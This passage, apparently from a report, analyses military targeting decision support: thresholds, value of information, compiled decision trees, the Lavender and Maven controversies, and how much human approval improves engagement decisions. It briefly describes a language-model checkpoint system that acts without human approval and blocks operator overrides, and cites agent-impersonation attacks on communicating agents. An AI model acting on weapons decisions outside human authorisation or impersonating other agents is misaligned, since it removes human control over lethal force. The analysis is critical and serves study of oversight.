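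The program Protos weighed the benefit of further calculation against the harm of delay. In one case, a patient had either a life-threatening breathing problem that required dangerous ventilation or a minor reaction. Protos calculated for 20 seconds, narrowing its upper and lower bounds on the probability of the breathing problem, and then recommended against ventilation. When the researchers reduced the assumed harm of delay, it continued for 40 seconds, until even the upper bound was below the threshold for treatment. The exact probability, computed afterwards, supported the 20-second recommendation, though the researchers caution that this doesn't always happen. One emergency physician, Rutledge, made all the judgements about how quickly delay harms a patient.

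For a ship, the threshold can move in either direction. While the aircraft is far away, holding fire risks little because the crew can still engage later, but they lose that option as the aircraft nears launch range. If the weight given to wrongly holding fire rises from 1 to 3, the threshold falls from 90% to 75%, and the contact at 79% now exceeds it without any new evidence. Once a hostile aircraft has launched its missiles, shooting it down achieves less, so the threshold rises again. An operator who sees the recommendation change might search the screen for a new reading that explains it, when only the threshold has changed.

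### What one more look is worth

The crew may also be able to gather more evidence before deciding. A decision network can calculate the value of an extra piece of evidence as the expected loss from the best decision now minus the expected loss from the best decision after seeing that evidence. The evidence has value only if some possible result would change the decision.

One reading earlier in the example, the aircraft had failed to reply and was closing and descending, but the receiver had not yet picked up the suspicious emission. The probability was 44%, and holding fire was the best choice, with an expected loss of 0.437 units. A suspicious emission would raise the probability to 79%, still below 90%, and the absence of one would lower it. The crew would hold fire either way, so the radar item has no value for this decision.

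A fighter could instead fly close enough for a visual check. Suppose the check is positive for 95% of hostile aircraft and 2% of harmless ones.

| Result of visual check | How often | Probability of hostile afterwards | Best decision | Expected cost it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 43% | 97% | Engage | 0.101 |
| Negative | 57% | 4% | Hold fire | 0.022 |

The check lowers the expected loss from 0.437 to 0.123, a reduction of about 0.31 units. The crew should send the fighter and wait for its report if doing so adds less than that to the expected loss. If the aircraft could reach launch range before the report arrives, the delay may well add more.

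A crew with time for only the radar item or the visual check should choose the visual check. An operator watching the screen could easily choose the radar item instead, because the emission raises the displayed probability by 35 percentage points, which feels like progress, while a request for a fighter changes nothing on the display until the pilot reports. The radar item might still help with a decision outside the model, such as whether to wake the captain.

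The same calculation can also determine whether to consult a person. Paterson and Fehling (2013), in *Decision Methods for Adaptive Task-Sharing in Associate Systems*, first published in 1992, designed software to manage robotic rovers on Mars, where a message to Earth and back takes 10 to 45 minutes. Their network includes the choice of whether to consult the human manager, an estimate of how well that manager interprets pictures, and the loss from waiting. Depending on these values, the software either consults the manager or proceeds alone. Under human-in-the-loop control of a weapon, the software may never proceed alone, however little information the operator would add by the model's estimate.

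### Why compile the model beforehand

Running the whole network live would use all the available evidence, but Lehner and Sadigh give two reasons to "compile" it into simple rules in advance. One is that calculating exact probabilities in a general network is NP-hard, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. This argument is weaker for small networks. Horvitz and Rutledge already noted in 1991 that other algorithms, some of them exact, could solve their networks of 37 and 81 variables faster than Protos could finish a full analysis.

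The other reason, which holds up better today, is that if people are to decide, they need a procedure they can carry out. Lehner and Sadigh observe that many team decisions are matters of life and death, and that many people think it unwise to delegate these to machines. Approximate methods that run on a computer during the event may be fast enough, but people can't perform them and find them hard to follow.

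The simplest compiled form is a table with the best decision for every combination of evidence. Heckerman and colleagues point out that its size doubles with each yes-or-no item of evidence, so 10 items need 1,024 entries and 20 need more than a million. They therefore also propose a tree, in which the crew examines one item and the result determines whether to decide now or which item to examine next. Many branches can end early, so the crew often needs only a few items.

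Lehner and Sadigh's version is the default tree. An end point of the tree contains only a decision. Every other point contains an item to examine and also a decision, namely the best one given what the crew has learned so far. Their algorithm builds the tree as follows:

1. Start with a single end point containing the best decision when there is no evidence.
2. For each end point and each item not yet examined there, calculate how much examining the item would improve the expected result. Multiply this by the probability that a case reaches that point.
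3. Put the item with the largest product at its end point, and add a new end point for each possible result, with the best decision in each case.
4. Repeat until the tree is large enough.

Multiplying in the second step keeps the tree from adding elaborate branches for rare cases. In the example, only 1.7% of contacts both fail to reply and close on the ship. The visual check is worth 0.31 units for such a contact, but about 0.005 units when averaged over all contacts.

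Below is a tree for the invented example, worked out by hand, with the radar item left out.

| What the crew knows | Probability of hostile | Item to examine | Result and next step | Decision if time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% | Identification signal | Reply: hold. No reply: continue | Hold |
| No reply | 16% | Flight path | Not closing: hold. Closing: continue | Hold |
| No reply, closing | 44% | Visual check | Negative: hold. Positive: engage | Hold |

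### When time runs out

The last column makes the tree usable under pressure, because the crew can stop at any point and still have a decision. Lehner and Sadigh suggest adding a time check before each item. If there isn't time to examine the item, the crew takes the default decision at that point.

These defaults are the best decisions on the evidence so far, given the penalty assigned to each kind of error. Suppose a commander facing a mass attack raises the penalty for wrongly holding fire from 1 unit to 12. The threshold falls to 43%, and the default in the bottom row changes from "hold" to "engage". If time ran out, the model would recommend firing on an aircraft that is more likely harmless than hostile. If the human were only on the loop and the weapon acted on the model's recommendation, the ship would fire by default. Armed forces can instead choose a default for its safety, an option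 discussed later with other design remedies.

### How good is the tree?

Lehner and Sadigh prove that each step of their algorithm makes the best possible single addition to the tree. They also prove, under a condition they consider mild, that any optimal larger tree would extend the same end point the algorithm selects. Neither result guarantees that the finished tree is the best of its size. An item that is valuable by itself may become redundant once two others are in the tree, but the algorithm will already have included it. Lehner and Sadigh see no way to guarantee the best tree except by searching through all possible trees.

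The example shows a different weakness. No single item can raise the initial probability of 2% to the 90% threshold. Even a positive visual check would raise it only to 49%. Every item therefore starts with a value of zero, and an algorithm that stops when it finds no improvement would produce a tree containing only "hold fire". Lehner and Sadigh's mild condition rules out such cases by requiring that an item's contribution to the whole tree never increase when other items come before it. They argue that violations will be infrequent because the item's value would have to grow considerably. That is less convincing for engagement decisions, where hostile contacts are rare and thresholds are high, because any increase from a starting value of zero violates the condition.

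Their second algorithm deals with most of this by looking several levels ahead and choosing the group of items with the highest average contribution. In the example, looking two levels ahead finds a combination that barely crosses the threshold (no reply and a positive visual check, 90.2%), and looking three levels ahead finds the full tree. They recommend four levels as almost certainly enough. The extra computation matters little because it is done before the event. *Flexible Policy Construction by Information Refinement* (2013) describes a similar step-by-step method. Its tests suggest that small trees, although imperfect, are available well before an optimal solution and are useful to a decision maker with limited time.

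Neither of Lehner and Sadigh's algorithms accounts for the effort of checking each item. In the example, the crew engages only if all three results are suspicious, so the tree has the same expected value whichever item comes first. But the flight path is already on the screen, while the visual check needs a fighter. An analyst has to notice this and put the quick items at the top of the tree.

Lehner and Sadigh acknowledge further limits. They didn't know how large a near-optimal tree would have to be for a real problem. Their method treats the value of an item as fixed, but it may change from minute to minute as a situation develops, for example when an aircraft approaches launch range. The tree allows for a shortage of time but is poorly suited to other problems, such as a failed sensor. The tree above has no branch for a broken interrogator, so a crew that recognises the fault has only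 the default decision.

A plan compiled in advance can specify how to respond to what happens later. *Naval Gunfire Support Under Uncertainty*, a 2017 paper by Keevers from Australia's defence science agency, models a ship that fires at a target without knowing how accurate its gun is. Suppose, using invented figures, that each shot carries a penalty of 1 unit and the target's survival a penalty of 5. The crew initially expects 25% of shots to hit, about as firmly as if it had seen two hits in eight shots. The first shot is justified because it reduces the expected penalty for the target's survival by 1.25 units. After two misses the estimate falls to 20%, and another shot would reduce that penalty by only 1 unit, which is no more than the penalty for firing. The ship can therefore sail with the instruction "stop after two misses". If the plan kept the estimate at 25%, the ship would continue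 firing until it hit the target.

Keevers found that simpler strategies like that one work well when the crew has good initial knowledge, but can fail badly when it doesn't, particularly near the point where the best decision changes. The model assumes that the target is an enemy, so it covers how to use a weapon but not whom to use it on, which is the other half of the problem in this report's example.

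Most of the work in all these methods comes before the event. Lehner and Sadigh say that a good network takes substantial effort to build, but that the effort is worthwhile because a force can reuse the network on similar cases. By contrast, updating a threshold for a new theatre with Ralston's method needs only new costs and a new prior. A crew can therefore adjust a network during an operation, but it will have little time to build one if it meets a kind of threat that nobody modelled.

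### Rules of engagement for a language model

Newer systems may state advance decisions in ordinary sentences instead of numbers. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots. A language model, software that generates text in response to text, turns commands such as "move the drone to the east gate" or alerts about unknown vehicles into instructions for the machines.

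The researchers wrote 30 rules for the system. Ten are rules of engagement, ten concern workflow and ten describe what each machine may do. One rule prohibits lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another requires the system to identify unknown vehicles and people before escalating. If intent is ambiguous, the system must "default to defensive monitoring". This serves the same purpose as the default decision in Lehner and Sadigh's tree, but uncertainty triggers it rather than a time limit. The researchers also chose this default themselves instead of deriving it from costs.

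The rules contain no probabilities, so the language model has to judge what counts as "confirmed" or "ambiguous". A contact at 79% could arguably be either. A commander can at least see a numerical threshold and object to it. In the checkpoint system, the cutoff depends on how the model reads a sentence, and it might change if an alert were worded differently.

For each command, a search program selects the three rules whose wording best matches it and adds them to the model's instructions. In the published example, an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate, and the program selects an inspection procedure, the rule about identifying before escalating, and a rule about restricted zones. The monitoring default isn't among them, although the identification rule supports a similar response. In the full list, the third rule forbids entering restricted zones unless there is a verified threat,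 but in the simplified example it is an order to protect the access points to those zones. A machine that followed the simplified version might break the rule in the full list.

After the model proposes a plan, a second check for violations runs before the machines act. Solanki and colleagues call this check independent, but it uses the same language model with different instructions, so a misunderstanding of a rule in the first step could easily recur in the second. Treating the two steps as independent is a form of double counting, as it is for sensors with a shared cause.

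The researchers tested four small open models on ten commands, using an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. The smallest, Gemma-2B, succeeded on all ten and took 4.17 seconds on average from command to completion. The slowest, Qwen-2.5-7B, took 6.79 seconds and had the lowest success rate. It never succeeded on the two commands designed to test the rules, one of which was an order to send everything to the east gate, leaving the other gates unguarded. None of the ten commands asked for lethal force, so the tests show little about whether the system would follow the rule against it. The simulation also had no sensor noise and no adversary trying to deceive the system.

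Under one of the critical rules, operator instructions cannot override the safety rules or the rules of engagement. This protects against a reckless order, but it may also prevent an operator from acting on knowledge the rules don't cover. The process also has no step at which a person approves a plan. Once a plan passes the automated check, the software sends the commands to the machines, and an alert from a drone can start the process without any human command.

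## Who is responsible for what: the analyst, the operator or the commander?

When the operator in the invented example sees 79% and a recommendation to hold fire, other people have already made most of the choices behind them. Analysts chose the hypotheses and estimated the probabilities, and a commander accepted the weight given to each kind of mistake. The table shows one plausible way for the ship to divide these tasks. Navies divide them differently, and on a small vessel one officer may do several of them.

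| Element | Who can set it | Who can see it | Who can change it during an engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Analyst | Analyst; the operator sees only the labels | Usually nobody |
| Priors | Analyst, from intelligence | Analyst, rarely the operator | Analyst, if reachable in time |
| Sensor reliabilities | Engineers and analysts, from tests | Analyst | The operator can exclude a faulty sensor but not correct its table |
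| Costs | Commander or higher authority | Commander and analyst | Commander, if the software allows it |
| Threshold | Follows from the costs | Operator, if the display shows it | Commander, by changing the costs |
| Target data | Intelligence analysts | Analysts see the sources, the operator a summary | Analysts, if somebody asks them |
| Live evidence | Sensors, and the operator's own reports | Operator | The operator can request another look |
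| Authorisation | Commander, who may delegate it | Everyone in the chain | The operator can refuse; the commander can withdraw it |

The hypotheses are the hardest part of the model to change. With a tree like Lehner and Sadigh's, the crew can only follow the branches. If the analyst listed airliners, friendly fighters and attack aircraft but no drones, the tree cannot identify a drone, whatever the sensor readings are. An operator who suspects a drone can reject the recommendation but cannot fix the model.

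A system's design partly determines what each person sees. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the Maven Smart System, the American targeting system, restricts data and adapts the screen to a user's role or security clearance. This lets allies share one operational picture without sharing all their classified data. But an operator could be shown a figure that depends on a source they aren't cleared to read.

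The costs are value judgements, so someone with the authority to accept the consequences should set them. An analyst still has to turn the commander's guidance into numbers. If the commander never sees the ratio of 9 to 1, the analyst has in effect chosen it. The commander may find the ratio easier to check if the analyst restates it as one harmless contact in every ten engaged at the threshold.

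A crew won't know about some of the harms an engagement could cause. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike may still divide a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people. Nobody can consult two advisers in the nine to 20 seconds available to respond to an incoming missile, so in air defence the advisers would have to help assess the possible harms beforehand.

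In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, US Army researchers McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) propose a looser division. Staff would adjust the criteria for comparing plans during an operation, for instance by giving more weight to capturing an enemy asset or to the safety of their own personnel, and the commander would still select the plan. Adjusting the weights would help when the importance of one of these aims really does change, but it may also change which plan looks best, and the commander needs to know that.

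### Following the display and overriding it

Suppose an analyst sets the prior at 10% because a tenth of the contacts off this coast were hostile last month. The enemy then withdraws most of its aircraft, the true share falls to 2%, and nobody changes the prior. After the same three readings as before, the display shows 95% and recommends engaging. The operator checks the readings, finds nothing wrong and approves.

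The operator decided correctly based on the displayed probability. But with the right prior, the probability is 79%, and the crew should hold fire. Out of 100 contacts with these readings, the operator would expect about five to be harmless, but about 20 would be. If this one was an airliner, an investigator who looks only at the operator's screen will find no mistake. The analyst may never have seen the aircraft, and the commander's threshold would have prevented the engagement if the probability had been right.

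An override can fail for the same reason. Suppose nothing has changed since the analyst set the prior, and the display again shows 95%. The operator notices that the aircraft is in a commercial air lane and judges that a harmless aircraft is four times as likely to fly there as a hostile one. That would lower the probability to 84%, so the operator refuses to fire.

If the analyst's prior covers all contacts off the coast, the refusal is correct. But the analyst may have calculated the prior only from contacts in that lane. In that case the 95% already accounts for the lane, the operator has counted the lane twice, and the crew should have fired. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the operator would need to know which contacts the prior covers, and have time to think about it, to tell them apart.

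### The dispute over Lavender

The division of responsibility is most disputed in the case of Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender worked from stored intelligence records about people, so the operator had no live track to watch.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on their similarity to known members of armed groups. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred selections and found 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One senior officer, B., reported spending about 20 seconds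 on each target, checking only that the target was a man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this. In its account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes three human steps: an analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under its rules, a person cannot be made a target solely because they are listed in Lavender. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" and denied using artificial intelligence to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

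That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". But he was discussing a system first used in 2021, and he doesn't name Lavender in the quoted passages.

Dwoskin (2024) investigated the same systems for the Washington Post in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The article also describes a percentage score for each person, but reports that vetting a recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues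 attacked people without any corroboration.

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the military describes what it designed the tools to do, while the newspapers' sources describe how officers used them under pressure. This is plausible, but some of Elliott's evidence is weak. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott doubts that an estimated ten lawyers on duty could have reviewed them diligently. At that rate, ten lawyers could have spent almost 17 minutes on each target. Those 100 hours also ended well before the army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists.

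The accounts may also describe different units. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures are thought to vary between sectors and commanders.

Kahn and colleagues go further in a footnote citing Dwoskin. They think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and write that Lavender's use reflected confidence levels that commanders accepted. Dwoskin's article only partly supports this. Its minimum of three minutes conflicts with B.'s 20 seconds, and its account of looser rules is consistent with commanders choosing how much certainty to require. But one of its sources also said that, at certain times, the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

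The two explanations are also compatible. A commander who accepts a 10% error rate may therefore let analysts spend 20 seconds on each name. One of +972's sources described roughly this: "Mistakes were treated statistically."

### How handovers lose information

Even in the IDF's account, a judgement passes from an analyst to an intelligence officer to a commander, and its uncertainty can be lost as it is passed on.

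According to Dwoskin's sources in the NZ Herald, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A commander could therefore receive an apparently established fact about a particular man that depended on how the team had chosen to label old records.

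A threshold that should only trigger a recommendation can also turn into an order. +972's sources said the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's selections as orders. One of them, B., said that on days without enough targets they attacked people with lower ratings, because superiors kept demanding more targets. The threshold then depended on how many targets the force wanted, when it should have depended on how much error was acceptable.

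A soldier described a similar problem in the article the NZ Herald reprinted. Before a campaign against about 50 buildings, his unit estimated how many residents remained by counting mobile phones in a district and dividing by its usual population. The software showed a green light at 25% or less, which was enough to pass a building to a commander for a decision. In a building that normally houses 40 people, 25% would mean ten people were still inside. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off, and a commander cannot learn any of this from the green light.

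The third handover is over time, from the people who build or test a model to those who use it later. Lavender's 90% accuracy figure came from a sample taken at one moment. When officers lowered the threshold, they added people the software had rated less likely to be militants, so its accuracy presumably fell. To use invented numbers, if 90% of the first 20,000 names are correct but only 60% of the next 10,000, the accuracy of the whole list drops to 80%. Officers who remember the original test may still quote 90%. The war also changed the data. B. said that many errors arose because a militant had given his phone to a son or brother.

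IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that software that rewards agreement with existing doctrine has the same weakness, and may perform poorly against an enemy using irregular tactics. Users can sometimes catch the problem. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed one of Maven's algorithms performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Those soldiers could see the mistakes in the images, but when a model selects people from records, its users may never learn who was really killed.

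### Dispersed responsibility and the commander's answer

These handovers support the argument that decision-support systems disperse responsibility. After the ship destroys an airliner, the analyst can truthfully say they only supplied a prior, the operator can say they followed the display, and the commander can say they approved a threshold and never saw the aircraft. Summers adds that governments can ban or restrict a physical weapon but find it much harder to regulate a judgement that is part of a process.

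The trend is older than AI. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces it from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped bombardiers calculate when to release a bomb, to satellite-guided bombs, which only required the operator to enter coordinates. With automatic target recognition, an operator can define a set of targets and an area in which to attack them, so the human decision comes earlier and covers more cases.

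But commanders arguably remain responsible for the rules they issue and the confidence levels they accept. Kahn and colleagues think people often blame the software for what is more accurately human error. They make an exception for procedures that instruct operators to apply the software's recommendations without critical thought, but people write those procedures. On this view, if commanders authorised the use of Lavender's lists at 90% accuracy, they are responsible for the 10% of names that were wrong, however little time the analyst took to check them.

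This seems right for commanders who knew the figure, understood what it measured and could have refused it. It is less convincing when someone lower down made the choice. One source told +972 Magazine that, because the number of attacks had fallen, he added about 1,200 people, "totally of my own accord", to a system that tracked when targets came home. He later considered this a serious decision, and said that such decisions were not made at high levels. His superiors may be responsible for letting him do it, but they had not chosen a confidence level for those 1,200 people.

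The argument also assigns responsibility for the policy but doesn't show that anyone judged a particular case. A 10% error rate applies to a whole list and can't identify which names are wrong. The IDF says its procedures require an individual assessment for every strike and do not permit approval by category, so accepting an error rate would not satisfy them. The section on law and policy covers commanders' legal duties.

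### Twenty people in place of 2,000

Software also changes how many people take part in the decision. The first section's comparison between a Maven cell of about 20 people and a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war comes from Probasco, who interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors. The smaller cell matched the larger one's wartime performance, but it did so in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco deliberately leaves out details of how the system is used, so the comparison doesn't establish which of the 2,000 people were checking something.

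Many of the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell were probably assembling data. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. If that was true of the 2003 cell, it did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty full-time analysts would then do a third as much, a much smaller loss than the drop from 2,000 people to 20 suggests.

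But people who assemble data can also check it. Someone copying a location from one system to another may notice that the two disagree. Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and error-prone, however, so automating it could make the data more or less accurate overall. A more likely harm is that people who all look at the same map will repeat one another's mistakes more often than people who work from separate sources.

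Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* calculates that this would leave under four seconds for each decision. That assumes the decisions are made one after another. Twenty people working in parallel could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's attention, or 36 seconds each from two people. A staff of 2,000 could spend two hours on each.

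In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says that analysts still have to validate the software's labels, and argues that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. That is believable for counting vehicles in an image, but less so for deciding what a building is used for, because the image may not show it. A later section examines the strike on a school in Minab during that war.

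Maven also brings target identification and attack closer together. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target that the software has detected, compares the available weapons and orders the strike, all in one interface. Elliott, writing about an Israeli tool that reportedly merged two such stages, argues that intelligence and operations staff need a firewall between them, so that the people who carry out strikes don't also decide whom to kill. Cox, a former military lawyer, disagreed in the comments, arguing that the two groups work together for good reason and that separating them would put civilians at greater risk. A force that uses a single interface can still require different people to validate the target and approve the strike.

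Policy decisions removed some American checks on targeting, regardless of what the software made possible. ProPublica describes how the Pentagon had begun to embed specialists in preventing civilian harm within targeting teams. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026), senators wrote that the department had removed these specialists from the teams that develop targets and had cut Central Command's group from ten people to one. Just Security puts the remaining civilian-harm staff at 10% of the original number. Meanwhile, the military increased its efforts to use AI, including Maven, for targeting and for reducing civilian harm, according to a report described by The Intercept (2026).

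A force could use Maven and keep those specialists. Without them, the remaining analysts have more targets to examine and fewer colleagues whose job is to object.

### Human authorisation for language-model agents

The language-model system at the simulated checkpoint had no step at which a person approved a plan. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) makes that step mandatory in a design for Brazil's armed forces. The design uses agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, consults data and operates other software. A coordinating agent receives a request from a commander, analyst or staff officer, divides it into subtasks and gives them to specialised agents, each with access to only the data and tools its role requires.

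In the joint air defence example, the agents combine information from several sources, which for a threat assessment might include radar detections, intercepted signals and intelligence reports. They then recommend a response and attach the evidence for it, and a human must authorise the response before it takes effect. When there are several targets, the agents help rank them by criteria the command defined earlier. At the level of a theatre of operations, they may propose courses of action for the operational commander to approve. On an individual platform, such as a ship, they may only issue alerts and suggestions.

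This makes clear who gathers evidence, who recommends and who authorises. It would also let a commander trace a finding to its source, which reports to Israeli commanders did not allow, according to Dwoskin's sources. But Braga and colleagues don't specify who sets the priors or the sensor reliabilities. An agent that estimates the probability of a threat needs both in some form, and a language model might supply them from its training without showing them. A commander could then check every piece of evidence and still not know why the estimate was 79% when it should have been 49%, as in the storm example.

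The chain of evidence could also contain forgeries. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on communicating agents, including one agent impersonating another, succeeded up to 100% of the time when the systems lacked adequate safeguards. Their design therefore requires agents to verify one another's identity.

They have not yet built a prototype. They propose to test one in a simulated joint exercise, measuring how many recommendations arrive with complete evidence, how long people take to approve them and how often people override them. A low override rate will be hard to interpret by itself, because the recommendations may be good or people may be approving them without examining them.

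## When does a human's approval make the decision better?

A human's approval makes engagement decisions better if the person rejects wrong recommendations much more often than correct ones.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 contacts approach a ship and 20 are hostile. The system recommends engaging 19 of the hostile contacts (95%) and 49 of the 980 harmless ones (5%). Only 28% of its recommendations to engage are correct, because harmless contacts are so much more common than hostile ones.

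Suppose one operator has independent evidence, such as a camera view that the system doesn't use, and approves 90% of the correct recommendations and 10% of the wrong ones. Another operator sees only the system's display and approves 90% of recommendations, whether correct or wrong.

| Who decides on the 68 recommendations | Hostile contacts engaged | Harmless contacts engaged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
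| Nobody (the weapon fires at all of them) | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Operator with only the display | 17 | 44 | 28% |
| Operator with independent evidence | 17 | 5 | 78% |

The operator who has only the display spares five harmless contacts solely because that operator engages fewer contacts of every kind. Switching the system off for a tenth of the watch would have the same effect.

The operator with independent evidence does far better, but 78% is still below the 90% engagement threshold from the earlier example. With a loss of 9 units for wrongly engaging and 1 for wrongly holding fire, the total loss is 442 units if the ship fires at everything the system flags, 47 if it fires only when this operator approves, and 20 if it never fires. This operator rejects nine-tenths of the wrong recommendations but would have to reject more than 96% of them to meet the threshold.

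### Information, time and freedom to refuse

The better operator needs information that the system lacks, enough time to use it, and the freedom to refuse.

The information has to help with the contacts that the system gets wrong, which aren't typical harmless contacts. The descending airliner in the storm example might look just as threatening on a camera. If the operator approves 40% of the wrong recommendations for reasons like this, the ship engages about 20 harmless contacts and the share of correct engagements falls to 47%. A navy that tested its operators on ordinary airliners would miss this problem.

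If the operator has time to examine only half of the recommendations, a ship with a human in the loop doesn't act on the rest. It engages about nine hostile contacts and two harmless ones, and leaves 11 hostile contacts alone. A ship with a human on the loop acts on the rest without waiting for approval, and engages 18 hostile contacts and 27 harmless ones.

The figures are also 18 and 27 if the operator has time to examine everything but a superior overrules half of the refusals. The operator may then see every mistake and still be unable to prevent many of them. Some of the Israeli officers who described Lavender reported being in a similar position.

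### The Responsibility Quantification model

Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model measures how much of the outcome depends on the human. It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. At each of the first three stages, the human and the machine can share the work and pass results to each other. On the ship, the system might read the radar, compute a probability and recommend firing, while the operator studies a camera image, combines it with the recommendation and decides whether to fire.

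The model then asks how well an observer who knew everything the machine had sensed, concluded and selected could predict the outcome:

human responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the outcome (whether the ship engages a contact) and *Y* is the machine's information and output. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding the results and reversing the sign. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the observer knows *Y*, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio is 0 if *Y* predicts the outcome with certainty and 1 if *Y* doesn't help predict it.

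When the operator has independent evidence, the ship engages 22 of the 1,000 contacts, which gives an initial uncertainty of 0.153 bits. The ship never engages a contact the system hasn't flagged, so no uncertainty remains for those contacts. The operator approves about 32% of flagged contacts, which leaves 0.908 bits for each. Only 6.8% of contacts are flagged, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.062 bits. This is 40% of the initial uncertainty, so the operator's responsibility is 40%. It is 10% for an operator with only the display and would be 0 for one who approved everything.

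But an operator who approved 32% of the recommendations at random would also score 40%, and would engage about six hostile contacts and 16 harmless ones. The ratio measures influence, which can be useless or harmful. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their theoretical calculations by assuming a rational operator, who departs from the machine's advice only when other information justifies it.

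Under that assumption, the human's responsibility falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from other objects and rises as the human gets better at it. Douer and Meyer measure this ability, called sensitivity, as the gap between the two groups' average readings relative to the spread within each group. In their main numerical example, where a fifth of the objects are targets, the human's responsibility drops below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the human's, and is close to zero once it is more than triple.

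An operator who weighs mistakes differently from the system's designers should have more influence, even with poor information. In one case, a large difference raised the operator's responsibility from below 10% to between 40% and 50%. The extra influence comes from this disagreement, which a commander could also settle beforehand by changing the threshold.

In the model, the operator has the same responsibility in the loop as on the loop, because in both cases the operator has the same information and can impose either decision. Only the action needed to do so differs. This is correct if the operator always decides in time. But the model does not include time, and when the operator doesn't decide in time, the two arrangements can produce very different results, as the half-examined recommendations show.

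The model makes other demanding assumptions. The operator must know the machine's error rates and use them perfectly, and the operator's observations must be conditionally independent of the machine's. Behaviour must also stay stable, so the model doesn't directly cover an operator who is learning or getting tired.

### Testing the model on people

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played factory inspectors who judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a classification system's result. For half of the students, the heights of good and defective items overlapped more, which made the task harder. Every student used both a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly,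 and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly.

| Student's own information | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

Students with weak information had almost four times the predicted influence over the decision when they used the strong system. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light. A second experiment with 30 other students produced nearly the same result (43% instead of the predicted 12%). It also confirmed that people rely less on a strong system whose threshold differs greatly from their own.

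Across the six conditions in the two experiments, predicted and measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.98. The model therefore ranks situations well, but its predictions can be off by 34 percentage points. The largest errors occurred where human influence made the decisions worse. The students could look at each rectangle for up to 30 seconds and learned immediately whether they were right. An air defence operator usually has neither that much time nor immediate feedback. The next section covers experiments with greater time pressure.

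An investigator may also want to judge a single past decision. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, give an example in which 20% of events are real signals and a system raises an alert. The probability of a signal is 72% given only the alert, 1% given only the human's own observation, and 8% given both. The human should therefore reject the alert, even though the system has higher sensitivity than the human on average. The rejection is still reasonable if the event turns out to be a signal. This is a good argument for letting an operator overrule a machine that is usually better, provided the operator has strong evidence in the case at hand.

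Their formula for an action's reasonableness is less convincing. It compares the exponentials of the expected values of the chosen action and the best one, so the result depends on the units used to measure losses. For the aircraft at 79%, firing would be 35% reasonable with losses of 9 and 1, but almost 0% reasonable if an analyst wrote the same losses as 90 and 10.

### The case against requiring approval

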